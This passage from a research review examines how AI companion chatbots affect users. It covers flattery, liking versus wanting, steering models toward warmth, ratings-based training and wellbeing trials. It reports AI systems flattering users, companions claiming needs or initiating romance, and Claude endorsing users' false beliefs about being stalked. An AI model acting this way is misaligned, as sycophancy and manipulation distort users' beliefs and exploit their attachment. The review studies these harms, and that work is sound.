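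Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that comparison explains the loss of satisfaction. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but in the flattered group the difference was only 0.13 points. A statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to this smaller difference, though it can't show which came first. The paper's title also combines two results, a finding about effort based on what people expected after a single chat, and a finding about satisfaction from the three-week study.

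In the last study, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels, and chose one to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) chose the flattering AI, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Some products do more than flatter users. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that expressed needs of their own, which made the users feel responsible for comforting them. When one user's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much the concert meant to her. Four of the people interviewed by Lee and colleagues said that their chatbot had suddenly begun to call them "wife" or "husband", or itself their "boyfriend",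 and that they saw this as the start of the relationship. These people hadn't planned a romance, and the chatbot's language seems to have helped start it.

### Preferences produced by the product

A company might defend a companion app by pointing out that its users prefer it to the alternatives. A critic could reply that the app made them prefer it, so their preference can't justify the app.

The critic's argument starts from the reason for trusting preferences at all. If a woman keeps choosing something, that is usually a sign that it suits her, because people tend to give up things that don't. But this only works if her preference depends on how well the thing suits her. If an app wins over everyone who uses it for long enough, whether or not it does them any good, she would prefer it either way. The strength of her preference as evidence can be written as a ratio:

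P(she prefers the app, if it is good for her) / P(she prefers the app, if it is not)

If 80% of the people the app helps come to prefer it, but only 20% of the people it doesn't help do, then a user's preference is some evidence that the app is good for her, because the people it helps are four times as likely to prefer it. If 80% of both groups come to prefer it, her preference is no evidence either way.

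A stricter version of the argument would dismiss every preference that a product helped to create, which would rule out far too much. Most people dislike their first coffee, and nobody prefers a particular friend before meeting them. A girl who hates her piano lessons at eight may be glad of them at thirty, and the lessons gave her the taste she now uses to judge them.

A pupil's gratitude alone doesn't show that her teaching was good, because a cult also teaches its members to value what it teaches. But education can be defended on other evidence. The pianist can play, and her neighbours can hear whether she plays well. She can also learn exactly how her parents and teacher shaped her taste and still be glad that they did.

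Acquired tastes can be harmless or harmful. Someone who learns to like olives gains a pleasure and loses nothing. A smoker's acquired craving is a poor argument for cigarettes, because he would have it whether or not they were harming him.

Friendship is the hardest case for critics of companion apps. Shi and colleagues point out that a warm colleague can also crowd out other confidants, so a companion app isn't bad merely because it does the same. Friends also flatter, and sometimes sulk when neglected. But a friend usually has other friends, gets tired and disagrees, and gains nothing from each extra hour of conversation. A company that earns more when people stay longer can build an app that tells millions of users it misses them, and keep that message because it brings them back. Users then return for a reason that has little to do with whether the app is good for them, which pushes the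 ratio towards 1.

This weaker version of the argument leads to different conclusions about the two sets of experiments. Many of Shi and colleagues' participants had underestimated how supportive an AI could be, and changed their minds after trying one. That is closer to learning to like olives, although the evidence would be better if the AI had been compared with a good friend rather than a terse stranger. Ibrahim and colleagues' flattered participants became less satisfied with their social lives, even though they spent no less time with people and felt no less understood by them. Their friends had probably stayed the same and seemed less satisfying only by comparison with a machine that always agreed. A preference for AI that developed this way would be weak evidence in the AI's favour.

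Posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI show the same contrast. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to a companion left more energy for "talking more to my human friends", a benefit those friends could confirm. Another compared preferring AI to men with "choosing filet mignon over a wrinkled gas station hotdog". Her preference may reflect the men she has met, or months of unfailing devotion may have changed her standards, and we can't tell which from her preference alone.

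Relying on what people wanted before they tried a chatbot doesn't solve the problem, because the participants who had wanted a human listener misjudged the AI, and others may avoid chatbots out of embarrassment. A user's opinion after a month away from the app would be more informative, because the app would no longer be reinforcing it. But some forum members described losing a companion to a model update as a bereavement, and bereaved people still want the person back after a month, so the opinions of users like these might still reflect grief.

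## Liking a chatbot, wanting it and approving of its answers

A company that doubts its users' stated motives can look at their behaviour instead, such as who presses the thumbs-up button and who comes back the next day. But the man with the ship's doctor may come back every night without enjoying it, and may give a thumbs-up to the doctor's advice about his sister before he has tried it. Ratings and return visits show fairly well what pleases people and what brings them back, but the evidence so far suggests that they are poor guides to whether a chatbot is good for its users.

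### Where the distinction comes from

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure people get from food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall how experiments on rats changed that view. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can judge from a rat's face whether it likes a taste. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain never ate or drank on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they didn't seem to enjoy it more.

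The two psychologists concluded that the brain produces liking (the pleasure of an experience) and wanting (the drive to seek it) in different ways. In 1993 they used this idea to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems oversensitive to the drug and to reminders of it, and this can last months or years. The reminders then trigger a stronger drive to take the drug, even if the pleasure of taking it has stayed the same or faded.

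*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* points out that this kind of wanting differs from the everyday kind and can be unconscious. In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for saline. The users insisted that both were placebos and that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more often.

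So a user's return to an app doesn't prove that he enjoys it, and he may be drawn to it without knowing. But Robinson and Berridge meant to explain compulsive use in a vulnerable minority. Even among people who try heroin, only 25–40% become addicted. The chatbot studies below use their distinction between wanting and liking but don't measure brain activity.

### Making a model warmer or colder

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to relationship-seeking AI in their four-week British trial. They used a steering vector to vary the model's warmth while changing as little else as possible.

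As text passes through a language model, each layer of the model represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some trait. If *A* stands for the activations at one layer and *v* for the steering vector, the later layers work from

*A* + λ*v*

where λ is a number the researchers choose. With this vector, a positive λ makes the model more relationship-seeking, a negative λ makes it more distant, and zero leaves it unchanged.

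To find *v*, Kirk and colleagues had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained *v* so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They applied *v* at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta.

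A written instruction can also make a model warm or cold, but users can talk the model out of following it. In simulated chats where the user asked for a change of style, such as to "act more like a tool", models given a written instruction shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

The trials used five doses, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At λ = 1 the model joked and claimed to have had its own experiences, while at λ = −1 it was formal and impersonal. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the model became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

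As a side effect, the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Because warmth and flattery increased together, the trials can't show which of them users responded to. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggest that flattery alone can change how people feel about the company of others.

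The main trial ran in spring 2025, and its 2,028 participants signed up to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier chats. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are less reliable than comparisons within each one.

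The main results compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones and leave out the unmodified model, so they measure the difference between a warm model and a cold one. This may be larger than the difference between a warm model and an ordinary one. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to λ = 0.28, which is already on the warm side.

### Liking and attachment over four weeks

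The table shows how much higher the warm models scored than the cold ones over the month. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm models minus cold models |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
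| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

People liked moderate warmth best. The model at λ = 0.5 was the most engaging, and attachment ratings also peaked at that setting. The warmest model was less popular, perhaps because claims of having had a childhood seem odd coming from a machine.

The warm models' lead on engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Over those 19 further sessions, ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in total, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 points. Kirk and colleagues describe the narrowing as habituation, meaning that people got used to the warmth and enjoyed it less, but that explains only the warm models' decline, which is about half of the change.

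A company that tested both kinds of model for one session would therefore overestimate how much people would later prefer the warm one. But it would have made the same choice after a month, since the warm models were still ahead. If their lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but nobody has tested that.

To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This measure, which they call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Over the same period, participants came to feel less understood by the model, and this decline was also slightly faster with the warm ones.

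Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. People can be sad when something ends even if it had begun to bore them, so part of the rise may be an ordinary reaction to an ending. The average difference of 6 points between warm and cold models is better evidence that warmth creates attachment, because both groups faced the same ending.

The statement is also an odd measure of wanting as Robinson and Berridge define it. Sadness at losing something resembles withdrawal, and they developed their theory partly because withdrawal couldn't explain why people go back to drugs long after it has passed. Someone can miss a chatbot without looking for another, or feel no sadness and still open the app out of habit a few days later.

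The question about future companionship comes closer to measuring wanting. Participants rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship before the trial and again at the end. After adjustment for their first answers, those with warm models ended 5.8 points higher than those with cold ones (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5). In the single-session trial, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and could easily have been chance. A month of warm conversation thus made people more inclined to want AI company, though they were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly.

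Kirk and colleagues also tested what people did. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the model. Pay was fixed, so anyone who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra pay. 44% of participants said goodbye, and they were much sadder about the ending than those who left at once (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100).

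The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. People with warm models were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth. Those who felt worse may have hoped for a kinder farewell.

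The trial can't show whether warmth brings users back, because the researchers paid participants to return every weekday. A participant who would otherwise have deleted the app after three days supplied four weeks of ratings.

### The 23% who wanted the model more while liking it less

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for how engaging and likeable they found the model and one for their sadness at the end of each week. They then sorted participants by whether each line went up or down.

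| | Liked the model more over time | Liked it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Sadder at parting over time | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Less sad at parting over time | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers call the 23.0% in the top right "decoupled dependency", a stronger term than their measurements support. In the main analysis, only the direction of each line counts, so a man whose enjoyment fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point belongs to this group. People could be included without losing sleep, neglecting their friends or trying and failing to stop. The sadness line is also based on only four weekly answers, the last of which came just before participants lost the model.

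In the table, liking and wanting seem to have mostly moved together. About 41% of participants liked the model less over time, and about 68% became sadder at parting. If these trends were unrelated, about 28% of participants (0.41 × 0.68) would have shown both, but only 23.0% did. The existence of this group therefore isn't evidence of a special process that separates wanting from liking. To show that relationship-seeking AI contributes to the pattern, the researchers had to compare people who talked to warm models with people who talked to cold ones.

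They report that comparison as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

Kirk and colleagues found one additional case of the pattern for every 23 people given a warm model rather than a cold one, a risk difference of about 4.3 percentage points. They also report an odds ratio of 1.28. Together, these figures imply that about 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with cold ones. Most of the people in the warm group who showed it would probably have shown it with a cold model too.

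The effect was larger for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, the combination most like real companionship. Compared with people who discussed politics with a cold model, they had a number needed to harm of 11, a difference of about 9 percentage points. If the pattern does lead to dependence, a difference of that size would affect many people on a platform with millions of users.

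In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from the AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) describes these results as "addiction-like patterns". As in addiction, people's enjoyment of warm models faded while their attachment grew. But the participants were ordinary adults who agreed to a short daily chat. A general sample like this would include few people who become seriously dependent, so the study may have missed them. The trial also used an older open model that was much smaller than the leading systems of the time. A newer model capable of richer conversation might stay enjoyable for longer, which could deepen the attachment.

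### Wellbeing in the same trial

Before and after the four weeks, participants answered questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social ties. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. People who used warm models and people who used cold ones ended with the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) and nearly the same social health (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10).

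These intervals are narrow, so this is better evidence than a small study that finds no effect. An average effect of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation over one month is unlikely, but a warm model could still have helped some people and harmed about as many others.

Warm models improved people's mood right after a chat by 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did, but the benefit shrank as the sessions went on. A company that asked users how they felt when they closed the app would have concluded that warmth was good for them.

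The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their feelings for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (−0.06, interval −0.11 to −0.01). Kirk and colleagues suspect that discussing feelings failed to help people rather than harmed them, because the emotional group did about as well as people who had had only one session, while the political group did better. That comparison is between people in two different trials, so it isn't randomised. The paper also reports the political group's gain as 0.09 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate is so close to the lower end of the interval that one of the figures is probably a misprint.

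Of the three ratings participants gave after each chat, helpfulness came closest to matching these outcomes. Warm models were more likeable than cold ones but no more helpful, and they did not improve emotional health. Emotional conversations were slightly more likeable than political ones (by 2.1 points) but less helpful (by 4.3 points), and the people who had them ended up with slightly worse emotional health. Only two comparisons support this, but a developer who has to rely on ratings would do better to ask whether a chat helped than whether the user liked it.

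### Why users approved of risky conversations

A thumbs-up is another kind of rating, which usually means that the user approves of an answer, whether or not the chat was pleasant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied such approval on Claude, along with a risk it calls disempowerment. The paper defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, replaces their value judgements with ones that aren't really theirs, or leads them to act against their values.

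If a woman asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulative, Claude could distort her beliefs by saying yes after hearing only her side. It could distort her values by telling her that protecting herself matters more than talking to him, when she doesn't think so. It could distort her actions by writing a break-up message that doesn't express what she wants, which she then sends unchanged.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation was of a kind that *could* disempower the user. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who has great influence over what patients believe and do about their health and usually uses that influence in their interest.

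Claude models screened about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, then rated the relevant ones from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors worked, puts severe potential at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

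The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The exact rates are uncertain. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could have achieved this while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones.

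To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of 563,612 that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this average, and the pattern was similar across subject areas.

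The most likely explanation is that these users got what they asked for. They typically asked questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", Claude gave a definite answer, and they rarely argued with it. Most people find a clear verdict in their favour more satisfying than a list of considerations. The woman with the boyfriend can also press the button before she has sent the message, when she knows only that it reads well.

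Part of the difference may come from the sample. Claude's approval rating rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025 while risky conversations became more common, so a disproportionate share of those conversations came from months when users gave higher ratings overall. If all of them had come from June 2025 or later, the timing alone would put their approval rating about 3 points above the average for the whole period. Many of the risky conversations were also very long, and people who are unhappy with a chatbot tend to leave sooner. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

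### Ratings after users act on advice

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, which they call "actualised" disempowerment. In the December sample, about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and about 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) showed signs of distorted actions. In some of the conversations about actions, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then come back upset. "I should have listened to my own intuition" was a typical reaction.

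Among the rated conversations, those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But the researchers identified these cases largely by signs of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Someone who sent a message Claude wrote and was glad of it would not count as a case. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that people stop approving of such advice once they have tried it. The December sample also contained no detectable cases of distorted value judgements, so that category's rating is presumably based on few conversations.

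More worryingly, users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it gave more thumbs-up than average. Some had come to believe that people were stalking them or that the police were watching them, and Claude had agreed. Most showed no regret, and someone who thinks Claude has helped them uncover a plot has good reason to be grateful.

Asking for ratings a week later would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would identify a message that a user regretted sending, because she would know by then how it had gone. But it would miss harm that the user hasn't recognised, and might even record it as a success.

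### How ratings shape a model's behaviour

Ratings matter beyond measurement because developers use them in training. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score *r*, and in the most common version the predicted chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

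P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 point raises a reply's chance to about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Developers now also use other methods, such as training on written principles, but Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback is still central.

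If people compare replies after seeing only one short exchange, the preference model learns what pleases them in that setting. Kirk and colleagues argue that this could be why modern chatbots are so sociable. In their trial, warmth had an 11-point lead in first-session ratings, while the rising sadness and fading enjoyment became visible only over weeks. Training a chatbot on those first ratings would make it warm, even if nobody at the company had decided to make users attached to it.

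Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless rewards disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt a chatbot to take over someone's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. The preference model then selected the reply it rated highest from random groups of these replies. If it tended to rate disempowering replies above others, it should have selected them more often from larger groups, which would contain more of them.

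The share of disempowering replies barely changed. The preference model favored them less than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. The test conversations were unrealistic by design, and the model that judged which replies were disempowering was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

One of the examples also shows that the label can be debatable. A user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both replies say to eat something and then return to the report. The first only gives instructions, while the second adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The judge labelled the first reply disempowering, but the preference model scored it 0.838 and the second −0.139. By the formula above, that would mean a 73% chance that people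 prefer the first reply.

The first reply seems good for a tired and hungry person who has asked for a decision. If the ratings of real conversations use a similar threshold, some of the approval that worried Sharma and colleagues was for good service. That makes approval harder to interpret, because a thumbs-up for "go and eat a banana" looks the same in the data as a thumbs-up for "yes, your colleagues are spying on you".

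### Satisfied and returning users

Continued use can be misleading evidence that a chatbot is good for people, even though they give up more time for it than for a rating. Experiments by Shi and colleagues showed that using a chatbot can itself make people prefer one. In Zhang and colleagues' year-long study of Character.AI users, sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing. Judging a chatbot by continued use can also count against a good one. If the ship's doctor persuaded the man to ring his sister, and he now talks to her in the evenings instead, the company's data would show a lost customer.

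*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, makes the most direct comparison between how much users like a chatbot and their wellbeing. It analyses 36,027 turns of chat from 52 Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's three-week randomised trial. The thesis classifies what users and the chatbot said, using 28 codes for users and 16 for the chatbot, and compares the results with users' reports of their wellbeing and of how much they liked the chatbot. It found no correlation between users' liking for the chatbot and their reported wellbeing.

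With only 52 people, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. A correlation would have to be above about 0.27 to be statistically significant, and a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about four times in ten. Also, if the study used the usual 5% threshold without correcting for the number of tests, about two of the 44 codes would appear related to any one outcome by chance alone.

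The codes linked to preference included treating the chatbot as a closer companion and praising it, but also emotional distress, harsh remarks about oneself and repeatedly going over the same worries. A largely different set of distress signs went with declines in self-esteem and social health. If distressed users liked Replika most, as these links suggest, a company that trained on users' ratings would be learning largely from people who were distressed at the time. Someone can give a reply a high rating because it brings immediate relief, yet be no better off three weeks later.

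## How wellbeing changes over weeks and months of use

A chatbot can make a lonely person feel less lonely within minutes. In trials lasting a few weeks, this relief hasn't led to lower loneliness, but chatbot users also haven't ended up lonelier than people given another solitary task. Over a year, people who use chatbots more for company tend to be slightly lonelier or less happy, but it is unclear how much of this the chatbots cause.

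### Straight after a chat

Much early research on companion apps relied on interviews with current users. People who dislike an app usually delete it, so those interviews were likely to be favourable. Julian De Freitas and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) with experiments that compared an AI companion with other ways of spending the time.

The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that loneliness fell more among people who talked to an AI companion than among people who watched YouTube, wrote in a journal or talked to a task-based AI assistant. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the task-based assistant reduced loneliness only slightly, and video games and social media did little to reduce it.

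The comparison with the assistant is the most informative, because an assistant also replies at once to whatever the user types. If the companion did better than the assistant, its warmth or attentiveness probably made the difference. Matching a stranger is a modest result, since few people would choose a stranger over a friend when they feel low.

The Review also reports that people who were lonelier beforehand felt less lonely afterwards. Some of that improvement would happen without a chatbot, because people who score unusually high once tend to score closer to their average the next time. The comparison groups help account for this, since their members' scores should fall back in the same way.

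The main weakness of such experiments is that they measure loneliness immediately after a chat. If the chat was pleasant, the rating is close to a rating of mood and may not predict how the person feels days later. De Freitas calls the benefit "emotional relief", which is a fair description.

### Two weeks with a stranger, a chatbot or a journal

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2026) tested whether relief from loneliness accumulates. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how the researchers, most of them at the University of British Columbia, recruited 296 first-semester students, many of whom had left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. They randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another new student, writing a single sentence in a journal, or chatting with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a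 caring friend. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% over two weeks among students who texted each other. It fell by about 2% among those who used a chatbot built to be supportive, and by about the same amount among those who wrote one sentence a day. Only the drop among students who texted each other was statistically significant.

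In the short term, students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Because the same people in the same trial got this relief but no lasting benefit, the trial is better evidence that short-term and lasting effects can differ than a comparison between separate studies would be.

In the messages the researchers analysed, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words doesn't explain the chatbot's failure. The students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it. That may be right, but the trial can't isolate this effect because a fellow student differs from a chatbot in many other ways, such as being able to invite someone to a study group. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of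 the students in the texting group exchanged contact details at the end.

The human pairs also had an advantage because they met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it did not, it was a poor test of what a chatbot could do. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

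Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which limits what the trial can show about people who are. Low initial loneliness doesn't explain Sam's poor result, though, because students with a human partner had no more room for improvement than Sam's group and still improved.

With about 99 students in each group, the 95% margin of error for a comparison between two groups is roughly 0.28 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting scores would narrow that margin, but the trial could still have missed a small advantage for Sam over the journal. The trial also found no sign that Sam made anyone lonelier, and UBC reports that the researchers caution against concluding that it did.

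After the trial, students with human partners were the most likely to continue, followed by those with Sam and then the journal writers. Yet Sam's users were no less lonely than the journal writers, which is another reason for a company not to treat returning users as proof of benefit.

### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* tested a commercial companion for slightly longer. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants took screenshots at the start and end of each session as proof, and averaged 6.6 days a week. Of the 183, 155 finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

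The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale covering experiences such as belonging to a community and enjoying time with other people. Groups of this size give a margin of error of about 0.31 standard deviations, so the trial is good evidence against a large average effect in either direction but provides little evidence about small ones.

The researchers found that the groups differed only in how much people wanted company. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. The Replika group scored higher after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and two weeks (1.94 against 1.49), but not at the end. Perhaps chatting with Replika made people more aware of wanting company. But the researchers made 18 comparisons, across five measures at three or four time points each, and about one of those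 would look significant by chance.

Replika may also have had less chance to affect participants than it would in ordinary life. They had signed up for a paid study rather than looked for a companion, and the researchers asked them, for security, not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive. Being able to share sensitive things is part of what people value most in a companion.

### A month with ChatGPT

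In the much larger OpenAI and MIT trial, 981 people finished four weeks of daily use. Fang and colleagues crossed three ways of talking to ChatGPT with three types of conversation, making nine conditions of about 109 people each.

The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four, regardless of condition. 404 Media quotes a more optimistic statement from an earlier version, that some use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness", but the revised abstract no longer includes it.

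These two results are easy to confuse. Participants chose for themselves how long to chat, so the randomised trial didn't show that heavy ChatGPT use makes people lonely. Suppose the researchers assign two women to personal conversations by text. One chats for the required five minutes a day. The other does the same until her flatmate moves out in the second week, and then chats for forty minutes a day. If she ends the month lonelier, her flatmate's departure is the more likely cause. Adjusting for how lonely both women were on the first day wouldn't account for this, because the flatmate hadn't left yet.

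To learn how extra time with a chatbot affects wellbeing, researchers would have to assign that time, for example by asking half the participants to chat for five minutes a day and the other half for forty. Some people would ignore the instruction, but comparing everyone by assigned time would still be a fair test.

The randomised conditions had no detectable effect on wellbeing. About 327 people used each way of talking, so the margin of error for comparing two of them is roughly 0.15 standard deviations, and large effects of voice or topic within a month are unlikely. Similarly, in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm and cold models led to nearly the same emotional and social health. Personal conversations in the OpenAI and MIT trial did change whom people wanted to confide in, so a month may be long enough to shift preferences but not wellbeing.

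However, the study had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether every version had made people slightly lonelier by the same amount.

### A year in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed people in their ordinary lives for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes the sample as 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, with an average age of 40. Participants answered up to four surveys, each covering the previous four months. At any one time, 26% to 30% had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking companionship.

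With repeated surveys, researchers can ask which change tends to come first. In its simplest form, the analysis fits two equations, where *L* is loneliness, *U* is social chatbot use and *t* is the number of the survey:

*L*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *L*(*t*) + *b* × *U*(*t*)

*U*(*t* + 1) = *c* × *U*(*t*) + *d* × *L*(*t*)

*b* and *d* can both be positive. A positive *b* means that people who use chatbots more are lonelier at the next survey than their earlier loneliness would predict, and a positive *d* means that lonelier people later use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict.

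Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, isolation and chatbot use each predicted the other over time. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Both analyses therefore support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only the first also suggests that chatbots make people lonelier.

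Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is more stable than feelings of isolation. A few months of chatting might leave someone feeling more isolated without changing their general sense of connection.

Measurement error could also produce this pattern. Suppose two people both say they feel "somewhat" isolated, but one is lonelier, and a single question is too crude to detect the difference. The lonelier person is more likely to be using a chatbot, and is also likely to report more isolation at the next survey because her first answer missed some of her loneliness. The increase would then look like an effect of the chatbot, even though the chatbot did not cause it.

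This error can be about as large as the effects in this field. In an invented example, chatbots have no effect on loneliness, use has a correlation of 0.2 with true loneliness, and people keep 80% of their loneliness, relative to the average, from one survey to the next. If 60% of the variation in answers to the single question reflects true loneliness, the analysis will show a false effect of about 0.05 standard deviations. If a better questionnaire raises that share to 90%, the false effect shrinks to about 0.02. A weak link that appears only with a single question therefore deserves some suspicion.

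Folk told 404 Media that the links in the two directions were small and of similar size. He resisted calling them a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives might cause them both to feel less connected and to use chatbots more. The study checked for some of these changes. According to Hedrih, people who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later but didn't use chatbots more, and no other major life event predicted more use. This makes it less likely that major life events explain the results, though the study wouldn't have counted a slow falling-out with a friend as one.

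Only 979 people answered all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

### A year on Character.AI

The year-long study by Zhang and colleagues followed people who already used a chatbot built for talking to characters. Of the 1,182 who took the first survey, 439 returned an average of 12 months later. The researchers tested whether early use predicted later wellbeing, both directly and indirectly through continued use. They also tested an indirect link from later use to wellbeing through time spent with other people in person. "Unclear" in the table means the confidence interval includes zero.

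| Measure of use | Early use, directly | Early use, through continued use | Later use, through time in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.03 (unclear) | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Companionship in users' own descriptions | −0.03 (unclear) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Companionship as stated main use | −0.03 (unclear) | −0.01 (unclear) | Not in the main analysis |
| Willingness to confide | −0.04 (unclear) | −0.02 | −0.02 |

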